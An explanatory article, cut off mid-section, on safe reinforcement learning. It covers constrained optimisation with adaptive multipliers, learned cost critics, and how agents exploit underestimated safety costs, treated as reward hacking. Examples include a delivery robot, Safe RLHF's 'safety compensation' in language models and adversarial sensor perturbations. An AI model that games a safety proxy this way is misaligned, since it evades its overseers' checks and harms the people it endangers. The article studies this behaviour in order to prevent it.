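# Why safe reinforcement learning agents can prefer high-reward actions of uncertain safety

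## Rewards, costs and estimates of safety

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to earn as much reward as they can while keeping harm below a stated limit. An agent here is any program that acts, receives feedback and adjusts, such as a robot arm controller, a driving system or a language model that drafts replies. Staying within the limit depends on identifying harmful actions, but the agent usually has only a prediction of which actions are harmful. It can then choose a high-reward action that only appears safe, because the data show the action's reward more clearly than its danger.

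Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the agent's policy, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. One whole run is a trajectory, and its total reward is the return. (Many algorithms count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, but this doesn't affect anything below.) The same policy can produce different trajectories because the world, and often the policy itself, involves chance. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, the average return over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probability.

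### Why safety gets its own number

The obvious way to make such an agent careful is to subtract from its reward whenever it does harm, but the right amount is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a suite of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If the fine is very heavy, the agent may never learn the task. In the technical paper behind the suite, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain that the difficulty arises because a designer who wants a certain level of safety cannot work out before training which fine will produce it.

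*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that, in one simulated task, agents trained with a penalty of 1 per unit of harm pursued reward and caused enormous harm, while agents trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. The right penalty also varies from task to task. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested the same penalty of 0.1 on several simulated robots that were meant to keep their average motor torque under 25%. The four-legged Ant met the limit and kept most of its reward (1,012, against 1,313 with no penalty). HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, also met the limit, but its reward fell from 2,990 to about zero. Swimmer lost most of its reward and still exceeded the limit.

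The alternative is to keep harm out of the reward and record it in a second number, the cost. The designer then sets a budget, which is the most cost a policy may incur on average. In Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 whenever the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. *ActSafe* (2024) describes robot navigation in the same way, with a reward for getting closer to the destination and a cost of 1 for each collision.

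There are other reasons to keep costs separate from rewards. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements tend to have a point at which they are satisfied, and a budget specifies that point directly. A rule such as "do not hit people" also applies from one job to the next, whereas the reward for assembling one product is of little use in learning to assemble another. In *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that budgets help with accountability, because anyone can check whether a system meets a stated budget and see when a designer loosens it. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

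Critics reply that somebody still has to specify the cost, and can get it wrong just as designers get rewards wrong, so separating the two only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already learn reward functions. That is a fair answer, but a learned cost function is itself an estimate of what people consider harmful.

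### The constrained problem and the multiplier

Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost and d for the budget. The constrained problem is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

This setting is formally called a constrained Markov decision process. It remains the standard formulation, and *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) starts from it. Some policies may achieve more reward than the best policy within the budget. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) call these tempting policies in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. Without them, the constraint would be unnecessary, because maximising reward alone would already give a safe policy.

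The constraint usually limits the average cost across runs. With a budget of 25, a policy that incurs a cost of 50 on half its runs and nothing on the other half is allowed. Only a budget of zero excludes harm altogether, because costs cannot be negative and the average is therefore zero only if every run has zero cost. Designers who want a stricter constraint can limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a given amount, or limit the cost in each state separately.

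Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no slot for a constraint. The usual remedy puts a price on cost. The price is the multiplier, λ, and the penalised objective is:

R(π) − λ × C(π).

Textbooks often write the penalty as λ × (C(π) − d), so that only cost above the budget counts against the policy. For any fixed λ, the term λ × d is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In practice, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step and trains as usual.

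With a fixed λ, this is the collision fine again. What distinguishes the constrained approach is that λ moves during training. After each batch of experience the algorithm compares the measured average cost with the budget and applies the update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. Cost above the budget makes harm more expensive, and cost below it makes harm cheaper. Taking the maximum with zero stops the penalty from turning into a bonus. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start λ at 1 and use a step size of 0.035. With those settings and a budget of 25, a batch that averages a cost of 35 raises λ to 1.35, and a later batch that averages 15 brings it back to 1.

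In theory, this kind of search can find a penalty coefficient λ that recovers the value of the best policy within the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a 2019 proof of this by Paternain and colleagues, who showed that the constrained problem has no "duality gap". But the guarantee assumes unlimited data and a λ that adapts. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of how a fixed λ can fail. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the point between the two ends where sin x equals the limit. With any coefficient below 1, the penalised minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. With any coefficient above 1, it jumps to 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary and makes cos x larger than it needs to be. No fixed coefficient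 gives the correct answer. The jump resembles what happened between penalties of 1 and 5 in the 2017 experiment, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

Adapting λ helps, but it doesn't guarantee that cost stays within the budget. On HalfCheetah, where the fixed penalty wiped out the reward, the adaptive method of Tessler and colleagues earned a reward of 1,547, with torque at 26.7%, slightly over the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why overshoot is common. The update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising while cost exceeds the budget and peaks just as cost returns to it. Cost then falls too far, λ drops, and the cycle repeats, with many of the policies along the way exceeding the limit.

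Sources disagree about how much tuning the adaptive method needs. Ramirez and colleagues found that it met the target on a classification task across step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that results depend heavily on the starting value of λ and on the step size. The warning seems more accurate for reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own data and measured costs are noisy. When Spoor and colleagues set a budget of 25 on one navigation task, a well-chosen fixed λ and two adaptive rules all exceeded it, with average costs between 25.5 and 30.8, even though the simulator reports every unsafe contact correctly.

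### Cost critics and safety models

Outside a simulator, and often inside one, an agent has to judge an action before seeing its consequences. It usually does this with a cost critic, a learned function that estimates the expected future cost of taking a given action in a given state and then following the agent's policy. Many algorithms train a cost critic alongside a similar critic for reward.

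A cost critic learns by bootstrapping. After each step, training moves the critic's prediction slightly towards the cost that just occurred plus the critic's own prediction for the next step, usually shrunk by a discount factor. Information about an accident spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it. Errors spread the same way, since each prediction is partly based on another.

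In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) built a critic of this kind that estimates the probability of future failure. It learned from labels that marked only states where something had already gone wrong, such as a robot lying on the floor, so it had to infer which earlier movements were risky. The estimate also depends on the policy that acts next. A step towards the edge of a table is harmless if a careful policy follows but dangerous if a clumsy one does. Data from an early, random policy can therefore make even cautious actions look unsafe, so the team trained the critic on runs in which it had already ruled out the riskiest actions. They did this in a setting where failures did little damage, then used the critic to restrain the agent on a new task, where the accuracy of its predictions depended on how closely the task resembled the training setting.

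Scarce data is the more ordinary problem. Accidents are rare in a well-behaved system, so a critic has few examples to learn from. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe But Not Sorry* that sparse or noisy cost signals make standard critics unstable and inaccurate. They compared one critic's predictions across a simulated driving area with the true costs and found that it underestimated the costs at the edges of the hazards, where an agent hurrying past most needs accurate predictions. Critics can also err consistently in one direction.

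"Safety model" is a broader term that covers any learned predictor of whether an action, a trajectory or an output is safe. Language-model systems rely heavily on safety models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, for example, classify prompts and replies by the risks they pose. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) distinguishes a true safety rule from a learned safety score. The true rule gives 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one, but the system cannot consult it. The system instead accepts any output whose learned score, between 0 and 1, reaches a chosen threshold, so an accepted output may still be unsafe.

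### Chance and safety uncertainty

Two routes can have the same estimated crash risk of 10%, even though one estimate is much more reliable than the other. Suppose ten thousand trips on the first route have produced about a thousand crashes. The outcome of the next trip is still unpredictable, but more trips would barely change the estimate. The second route has had hardly any trips, so its 10% is a guess that could easily turn out to be 2% or 30%. The unpredictability on the first route is due to chance, which the technical literature calls "aleatoric" uncertainty. The second route also has safety uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about how dangerous an action is. This kind of uncertainty is called "epistemic", and more data could reduce it.

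*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the difference may not matter for a single decision that cannot wait. If 10% is the best available estimate of the crash rate on both routes, the expected cost of one trip is the same. The difference matters a great deal over many trips. A robot that takes the well-travelled route a thousand times will crash close to 100 times. If the unfamiliar route is equally likely to have a crash rate of 0% or 20%, the expected number of crashes over a thousand trips is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or about 200. A policy that looked acceptable on average may therefore be far over its budget every day.

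Uncertainty about safety shrinks slowly with more trials. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error in an estimated coin bias falls as one over the square root of the number of tosses, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses. When an agent estimates the risk of a crash this way, some of the extra trials end in crashes.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model in use and is unambiguous only once that model is fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, if accidents on a route happen only at shift changes, an agent can foresee them if it has a timetable but must otherwise treat them as chance.

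### The delivery robot

A delivery robot choosing between a corridor and a shortcut to its destination shows the difference between reward, cost and estimated safety. The example resembles an earlier Mars rover task by Tessler and colleagues, in which a simulated rover crosses a grid of rocks and the shorter path passes more of them.

| | Corridor | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Return per trip | 10 | 16 |
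| True accident probability | 0 | 0.4 |
| Safety model's estimate | 0 | 0.15 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0 | 0.15 |

The example assumes that the corridor has no accidents and that the robot's designers know this. An accident on the shortcut has a cost of 1, and a trip has at most one accident, so the expected cost of a trip equals the probability of an accident. An accident does not change the return of 16, because the example counts harm only in the cost.

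The standard error measures how far an estimate of this kind typically lies from the truth. Here it is as large as the estimate, which is roughly the precision that six trial trips would give. The true value lies about 1.7 standard errors above the estimate. This is unlucky but not extraordinary, because a route with an accident probability of 0.4 will produce at most one accident in six trips about 23% of the time.

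The budget is 0.2 accidents per trip, or one accident in five trips. This is higher than any real delivery firm would tolerate, but round numbers keep the arithmetic short. Where the example uses a fixed multiplier, λ is 20, so each expected accident reduces the return by 20. The robot's training process has access to the estimate and its standard error, but not to the figure of 0.4.

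## Accepted risk, exploited error and exploration accidents

Suppose the delivery robot has an accident on the shortcut. The designers may have known the risk and accepted it, the safety model may have underestimated the danger, or the robot may have been on a trial run to find out how dangerous the route is. The accident alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether anything went wrong.

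In the case of accepted risk, the designers know that the shortcut's accident probability is 0.4. Using the shortcut on every trip would exceed the budget of 0.2 accidents per trip, but using it on half the trips meets the budget exactly and earns an average return of 13, midway between 10 and 16. Over a thousand trips the robot has about 200 accidents, as the budget allows. The designers may later regret setting that budget, but training has produced the behavior they specified.

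In exploited error, the training process has only the estimate of 0.15. Since this is below 0.2, the shortcut looks allowed on every trip, and the policy that always takes it looks best. The robot earns 16 per trip instead of 13 only because of the error, and it has about 400 accidents in a thousand trips, twice the permitted number.

An exploration accident happens while the robot is using the shortcut to learn about it. Six trial trips cause 2.4 accidents on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one. Xu and colleagues treat safe exploration during training and satisfying the constraint after deployment as separate requirements. Some methods deliberately favour uncertain actions because the agent learns most from them.

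The cases differ in what would change if the training process learned the true figure of 0.4. Under accepted risk, nothing would change. Under exploited error, the robot would halve its use of the shortcut. Under exploration, the trial trips would no longer be useful.

These categories can still be hard to tell apart. A robot that keeps recording accidents and training on them will soon correct its estimate. A hundred shortcut trips produce about 40 accidents, enough to estimate the accident rate with a standard error of about 0.05. The early accidents then resemble exploration, although nobody planned them as such. An exploited error lasts when training has stopped, when the agent learns only from old records, or when the faulty model used to approve an action is also used to score the result.

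### The safety estimate as a proxy

Reward hacking, informally, is doing well on an imperfect measure of what the designers want while doing badly on the real thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call the measure that training maximises the proxy, and write J for a policy's expected return. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

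J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it leaves out the kitchen, it never gives a worse result a higher score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

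The definition applies to the delivery robot once its safety estimate enters the training objective, even though the reward is correct and only the estimate is wrong. With λ at 20, the shortcut's true penalised score is 16 − 20 × 0.4 = 8, which is worse than the corridor's 10, but its estimated score is 16 − 20 × 0.15 = 13, which is better. The proxy is the penalised objective with the estimated cost, and the true objective is the same formula with the true cost. For a fixed λ, both are ordinary reward functions, so the results of Skalse and colleagues apply to them.

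The main result covers the case where every policy is available. A proxy can then be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

The proof is short if a policy may begin with a random draw. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is constant. Then one policy is best under both measures and another is worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability p and the worst policy otherwise. Their value rises steadily with p under either measure, so any other policy must match one mixture under the proxy, say at p = a, and one under the true reward, say at p = b. If a and b differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one measure and lower under the other, which unhackability rules out. So a equals b for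 every policy, and the two rankings are identical.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state. It also holds among nearly optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones. An error in estimated cost that changes the ranking of policies at all, even by turning a difference into a tie, must therefore also reverse the order of some pair.

But a reversal somewhere in the space of policies doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because training may never reach the policies concerned, or the difference between them may be too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to maximising a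 reward. This helps if the cost function is known, but a learned cost function is itself a proxy, and the shortcut satisfies the estimated constraint while violating the true one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies errors in predicting an action's outcome rather than errors in the reward. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The paper defines a world model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The robot's situation is closer to this than to a wrong reward, because an error about the probability of an accident is an error about an action's outcome.

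The paper considers policy sets that contain an "open subset", which is roughly a policy together with all slight variations in its action probabilities. It proves that on such a set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or unless all policies have equal value in the model or in reality. The earlier proof doesn't transfer, because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change helps in the model and hurts in reality, the model and reality rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no small change to any policy does this, the two rankings must be the same. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out exploitation either.

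Skalse and colleagues showed that, for a finite set of policies and outside degenerate cases, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. But the 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models.

There is some comfort in a further result about the size of the reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most δ. Let H be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead over which rewards still count. The model and reality cannot then disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in each direction, provided that:

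H < √(ε/δ).

The worst possible reversal therefore grows with δ × H². If δ is 0.001, the bound at a horizon of 10 is 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible return of 10. At a horizon of 100, the bound is 10, which is 10% of the largest possible return of 100. Actual reversals may be much smaller.

### Tempting policies and tempting data

A reversal is most dangerous when the unsafe policy also has a high reward. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) formally defined tempting policies as those with a higher reward than the best permitted policy, and proved that they all violate the constraint. Any policy that satisfies the constraint is itself permitted, so its reward can't exceed that of the best permitted policy.

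With the true accident probability, the robot's best permitted return is 13, so any policy that takes the shortcut on more than half the trips is tempting. But not every policy that exceeds the budget is tempting, because a robot that drove badly along the corridor could exceed it and earn very little.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, if tempting policies exist and a policy may choose at random between whole behaviours at the start of a run, the best permitted policy spends the entire budget. If it left some unspent, mixing in a little of a tempting policy would raise the return without breaking the constraint. The share of runs to give to the tempting policy is:

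(budget − cost of safe policy) / (cost of tempting policy − cost of safe policy).

For the robot, this is (0.2 − 0) / (0.4 − 0), or one half, the same as in the accepted-risk policy. So the ideal solution has no safety margin, and even a slight underestimate of the danger puts it over the budget.

To test how fragile such policies are, Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots to near-zero cost and then slightly altered their sensor readings. One of their attacks chose the alterations that would most increase reward, regardless of safety. In a task that rewarded a car for running fast and assigned a cost to crossing boundaries or speeding, this attack raised average reward from 561 to 625 and average cost from 0.16 to 184, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement. Because the alterations were deliberate, the experiment shows how much harm an error in this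 direction can do but provides little evidence of how often ordinary sensor errors cause such harm.

An agent can also learn to prefer unsafe actions from recorded data. Learning only from such data is attractive partly because the agent has no exploration accidents of its own. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compare the best return among recorded trajectories within the cost limit with the best return among those at or above it. If the second is higher, an agent that greedily maximises reward is likely to break the limit.

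They acknowledge that the measure works less well where luck plays a large part. About 60% of the delivery robot's shortcut trips, for example, end without an accident, and the log records each of these as a return of 16 at zero cost. The best trip within the limit has the same return as the best trip over it, so comparing the two gives no warning.

The same paper explains why errors in cost matter more than errors in reward. Adding 3 to every policy's estimated return doesn't change which policy is best. But costs have to stay within a fixed limit, so subtracting 0.25 from every estimated cost would lower the shortcut's estimated cost from 0.4 to 0.15 and make this forbidden policy look permitted.

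In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call a dataset tempting if a tempting policy collected it. They trained eight existing methods on such data in six simulated driving and flying tasks, and the average cost exceeded the limit in 37 of the 48 combinations of method and task. Plain imitation of the data exceeded it in all six tasks, as did two methods that combine a multiplier with a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour. Designers add that penalty because an agent cannot reliably judge actions missing from the data, but here the recorded behaviour was unsafe. The paper's own method used a generative model to produce trajectories with high reward and low cost, and it stayed within the limit in all six tasks.

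The 37 violations should not all be counted as exploited errors. The data recorded the costs correctly, and an agent can break a limit just by copying unsafe behaviour, even if no estimate of the danger is too low.

### When safe runs pay for dangerous ones

A budget on average cost allows some dangerous runs if enough others are safe, even when every cost is correct. Language models provide a clear example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits two models, one that scores helpfulness (the reward) and one that scores harmfulness (the cost). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the method then solves the usual constrained problem with a multiplier that changes during training.

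In Safe RLHF, unlike in the robot tasks, costs can be negative, and safer answers have lower costs. Even a budget of zero then rules out very little, because safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives the example of a model that answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint, although the second answer is unsafe.

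They also observed this in training, starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer. In another test, Safe RLHF brought a small Llama model's average cost to −6.9, well below the limit of zero, but about 23% of its answers were still unsafe according to the cost model.

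Their remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0) in the penalty, so that very safe answers earn no credit that could offset unsafe ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca, this raised the share of safe answers from 91% under Safe RLHF to 96%, as judged by the cost model that both methods had trained against. When GPT-4 was the judge, the shares were 51% and 72%. The drop from 91% to 51% is consistent with exploited error, in which training finds answers that merely look safe to the cost model. It does not establish exploited error, because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts and the original model's share also fell, from 44% to 24%.

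Other researchers have kept the budget but asked for more certainty or better protection against rare disasters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds one that holds with high probability. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, and let the designer give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One choice of weights gives conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost in the worst share of cases:

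CVaR_α = (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from α to 1.

Here Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of outcomes do not exceed. When α is 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes. If a policy has a cost of 50 on half its runs and 0 on the rest, its CVaR is 50, twice its average cost.

For the delivery robot, a limit of 0.2 on CVaR at this level is much stricter than the same limit on the average. It allows an accident on at most a fifth of the worst tenth of trips, which is 2% of all trips. If the designers know the shortcut's true accident probability, 0.4, the robot may take the shortcut on only 5% of trips, and its average return falls from 13 to 10.3.

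Chittepu and colleagues found that the version weighted by CVaR gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before safety training. As expected, its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's but its tail cost was lower. It also scored lower on helpfulness. These safety figures came from the same cost model used in training. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, judged by another language model, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, lost on 25% and tied on the rest, a lead smaller than the variation between training runs.

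CVaR measures risk under a given distribution of costs, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about that distribution. Two routes with the same estimated accident probability have the same CVaR, even if one estimate comes from ten thousand trips and the other from six. The robot had about a 5% chance of completing its six trial trips on the shortcut without an accident. If it had done so, a simple count would have put the accident probability at zero, and CVaR would have been zero at every level of α, however cautious the designer meant to be.

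The same goes for the other repairs. An unsafe answer that the cost model scores at −3 adds nothing to a penalty based on max(C, 0). A guarantee about the cost model's average score holds even if the model is wrong about which answers are harmful.

### Which accidents are reward hacking?

One might object that only exploited error counts as reward hacking. We think of hacking as a gap between what the designers wanted and what the agent's objective rewarded. Accepted risk involves no such gap, because the designers set the budget and the robot kept to it. In an exploration accident, the robot took the shortcut to gather information, so the accident doesn't show that any measure overrated the route.

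The objection seems right, and one could go further and argue that even exploited error isn't reward hacking, because the reward was correct. That argument is hard to defend with a fixed multiplier, since the estimated cost is part of the number that training maximises. It is stronger with a separate budget, and "exploitation", the 2026 paper's word for wrong predictions under a correct reward, may then be the better label, though the choice matters little.

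It matters more whether the budget matches what the designers want. A delivery firm that tolerates one accident in five trips has accepted a risk, but a developer who wants no harmful answers, and limits the average cost only because that is easier to train, has introduced another proxy. Suppose one language model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and 5, and another answers both at −1. The first model is safer by average cost, but the developer, who wants no harmful answers, would rank the second as safer. Skalse and colleagues describe this kind of reversal. A better cost model would not remove it, because all four scores are already correct.

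## How reward outweighs a weak safety signal

When training subtracts λ times the estimated cost from the return, the delivery robot prefers the shortcut if the shortcut has the higher penalised score. Write R for return and Ĉ for estimated cost. The shortcut wins if:

R(shortcut) − λ × Ĉ(shortcut) > R(corridor) − λ × Ĉ(corridor).

Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

R(shortcut) − R(corridor) > λ × (Ĉ(shortcut) − Ĉ(corridor)).

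So the agent prefers the risky action when the gain in return exceeds λ times the estimated extra cost, regardless of the true cost.

The robot's shortcut returns 6 more than the corridor and λ is 20, so the two routes tie at an accident probability of 6/20, or 0.3. The corridor scores 10. The shortcut scores 13 at the estimated probability of 0.15 but only 8 at the true probability of 0.4. An underestimate changes the robot's choice only if it falls below 0.3. An estimate of 0.35 would also be too low, but the robot would still take the corridor.

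Six trial trips are too few to show reliably whether the true accident rate is above or below 0.3. If the robot estimates the rate by counting accidents, it has to see at least two before it takes the corridor, and it has a 23% chance of seeing fewer. After 60 trips, the chance of an estimate below 0.3 is still about 4%.

The penalty is the product of λ and the estimated accident probability, so underestimating the probability has the same effect as lowering λ. An estimate of 0.15 at λ = 20 gives the same penalty as the correct figure of 0.4 at λ = 7.5. The designers could compensate by raising λ above 40, but the higher λ would apply to every route. Suppose a third route has a return of 13 and an accident probability that the designers know to be 0.1, well within the budget. It beats the corridor at λ = 20, with a score of 11, but loses to it at λ = 40, with a score of 9.

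The signal can be weak even when the estimate is perfect. If the firm doubled all its rewards and kept λ the same, the shortcut's advantage in return would be 12 and the break-even probability would be 0.6. The robot would then take the shortcut even if it knew the true probability.

### A price that is too low

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested two fixed penalties on tasks that reward unsafe behaviour by design. In one, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, past the lane edge at 1.8 metres. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop that rises above a 3-metre ceiling. The agent lost either 1 or 1,000 points for every step outside the safe region. The simulator detected every violation, so the penalty signal contained no errors.

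With a penalty of 1, the vehicle stayed in its lane throughout only 1.8% of test runs, and the drone stayed below the ceiling in 47.3%. With a penalty of 1,000, those rates rose to 100% and 99.9%.

The reward formula shows why a penalty of 1 was too small to keep the vehicle in its lane. The formula deducts 50 × (distance from the path / 1.8)² at each step, along with smaller amounts for errors in speed and heading. Where the path runs furthest outside the lane, a vehicle at the lane's edge is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 points per step. Leaving the lane to follow the path avoids that loss and incurs a penalty of only 1. Counting only sideways distance, leaving increases the total reward once the path runs more than about 25 centimetres outside the lane. Some violations did not increase the reward, however. The worst went 8.12 metres beyond the limit, far past the path, so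 some of these policies were also bad at driving.

By the same calculation, a penalty of 10 might have been enough. The penalty of 1,000 raised the typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Yun and colleagues' own method, which corrects any action from which a backup controller could not recover, had no violations and an error of 0.53 metres. It needs a model of how the vehicle moves, but its result shows that the heavy penalty reduced performance more than safety required.

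### A multiplier that lags

An adaptive multiplier should reach the right penalty weight by itself, but this can take many updates. With the true costs, λ has to exceed 6/0.4, or 15, before the robot prefers the corridor. Suppose λ starts at zero with a step size of 0.05. While the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, its cost exceeds the budget by 0.2, so each update adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to λ. Reaching 15 takes 1,500 updates. If each update follows a batch of 100 trips, the robot has about 60,000 accidents before the penalty changes its choice. With the starting value of 1 and step size of 0.035 that Spoor and colleagues used, it would take 2,000 updates.

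The delay depends heavily on units. If the designers recorded accidents per hundred trips, the shortcut's cost would be 40 and the budget 20. The robot would then prefer the corridor once λ exceeded 0.15, and the first update would raise λ by 1. With the same step size, the robot would change its route after one update instead of 1,500. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would lengthen the delay, because λ would have to rise 100 times as far.

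Once λ passes 15, the robot switches to the corridor, its cost drops to 0.2 below the budget, and λ falls by 0.01 per update until the robot prefers the shortcut again. The robot therefore alternates between the routes, using each about half the time. Its cost averages 0.2 over many updates, as intended, but at any moment the policy is either over the budget or well under it. A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but this is a simple version of the cycle that Stooke and colleagues describe.

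Yun and colleagues also tested an adaptive multiplier with a budget of zero. It kept the vehicle safe in 30.0% of runs and the drone in 58.6%, better than the penalty of 1 but far worse than the penalty of 1,000. Measured cost can never be below zero, so the update rule can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. The poor results may be due to λ rising slowly, though unstable training could also have produced them. Results differed greatly between training runs, and in some the vehicle was never safe.

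### A multiplier that collapses

An underestimate can remove the penalty entirely, which is worse than delaying it. Suppose the training process updates λ with the safety model's estimate instead of a count of real accidents. The estimated cost of 0.15 is 0.05 below the budget, so each update lowers λ by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. From a starting value of 20, λ reaches zero after 8,000 updates. The robot then chooses by reward alone for as long as the estimated cost stays within the budget.

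Starting with a higher λ only delays this. At λ = 60 the shortcut scores 16 − 60 × 0.15 = 7, so the robot takes the corridor at first. It incurs zero cost there, so λ falls by 0.01 per update. After 2,000 updates λ reaches 40 and the shortcut becomes the better choice. λ keeps falling and reaches zero 16,000 updates later.

Updating λ from real accident counts would prevent the collapse, even if the penalty on each action still used the faulty estimate. The recorded cost would be 0.4, so λ would rise by 0.01 per update, from 20 to 40 in 2,000 updates. Just above 40, λ would be large enough to make up for the low estimate, and the agent would choose the corridor. Using an upper confidence bound would also make λ rise, because the estimate plus one standard error is 0.3, which is above the budget.

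Real counts of safety violations are often unavailable, which is usually why designers train a safety model. They then have to use the same model to set the penalty for each action and to check whether the policy stays within its safety budget.

### One label for a whole run

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, argue that people often find it easier to recognise an unsafe run than to assign a number to each unsafe action. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be right at low speed to avoid a pothole but wrong at high speed on a clear road. A fixed penalty per second outside the lane cannot distinguish these cases, but somebody watching the drive can say whether it was acceptable.

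Such labels are easy to collect, but they contain little information. A simulated robot may take 1,000 actions in a run, and one label shows only whether something went wrong, not when or why. Working out which actions were responsible is called credit assignment.

Suppose a supervisor labels each of the delivery robot's 20-trip shifts as safe if it had no accidents and unsafe otherwise. If the robot uses the shortcut on ten trips per shift, 99.4% of shifts are unsafe, so a safety model can be right almost every time by predicting "unsafe" for every shift, without learning which route causes the accidents. If the robot uses the shortcut once per shift, 40% of shifts are unsafe, but the model has to identify the one trip in 20 that affects the label. The model learns most from the labels when shifts vary both in how often the robot took the shortcut and in whether an accident occurred.

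The safety signal can be weak even if the model classifies whole runs well. Training requires a cost for each action, and a model that spreads cost evenly over the actions in a run gives a dangerous action only a slightly higher estimated cost than a harmless one. By the break-even condition, a small gain in return is then enough to outweigh the difference.

### Log-probabilities as safety scores

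Low and Kumar used a recurrent neural network for credit assignment. The network processes a run one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, which matters because safety can depend on history. In one of their tasks, a walking robot had to keep its average speed over the past 50 steps below a limit, which can't be checked from a single moment.

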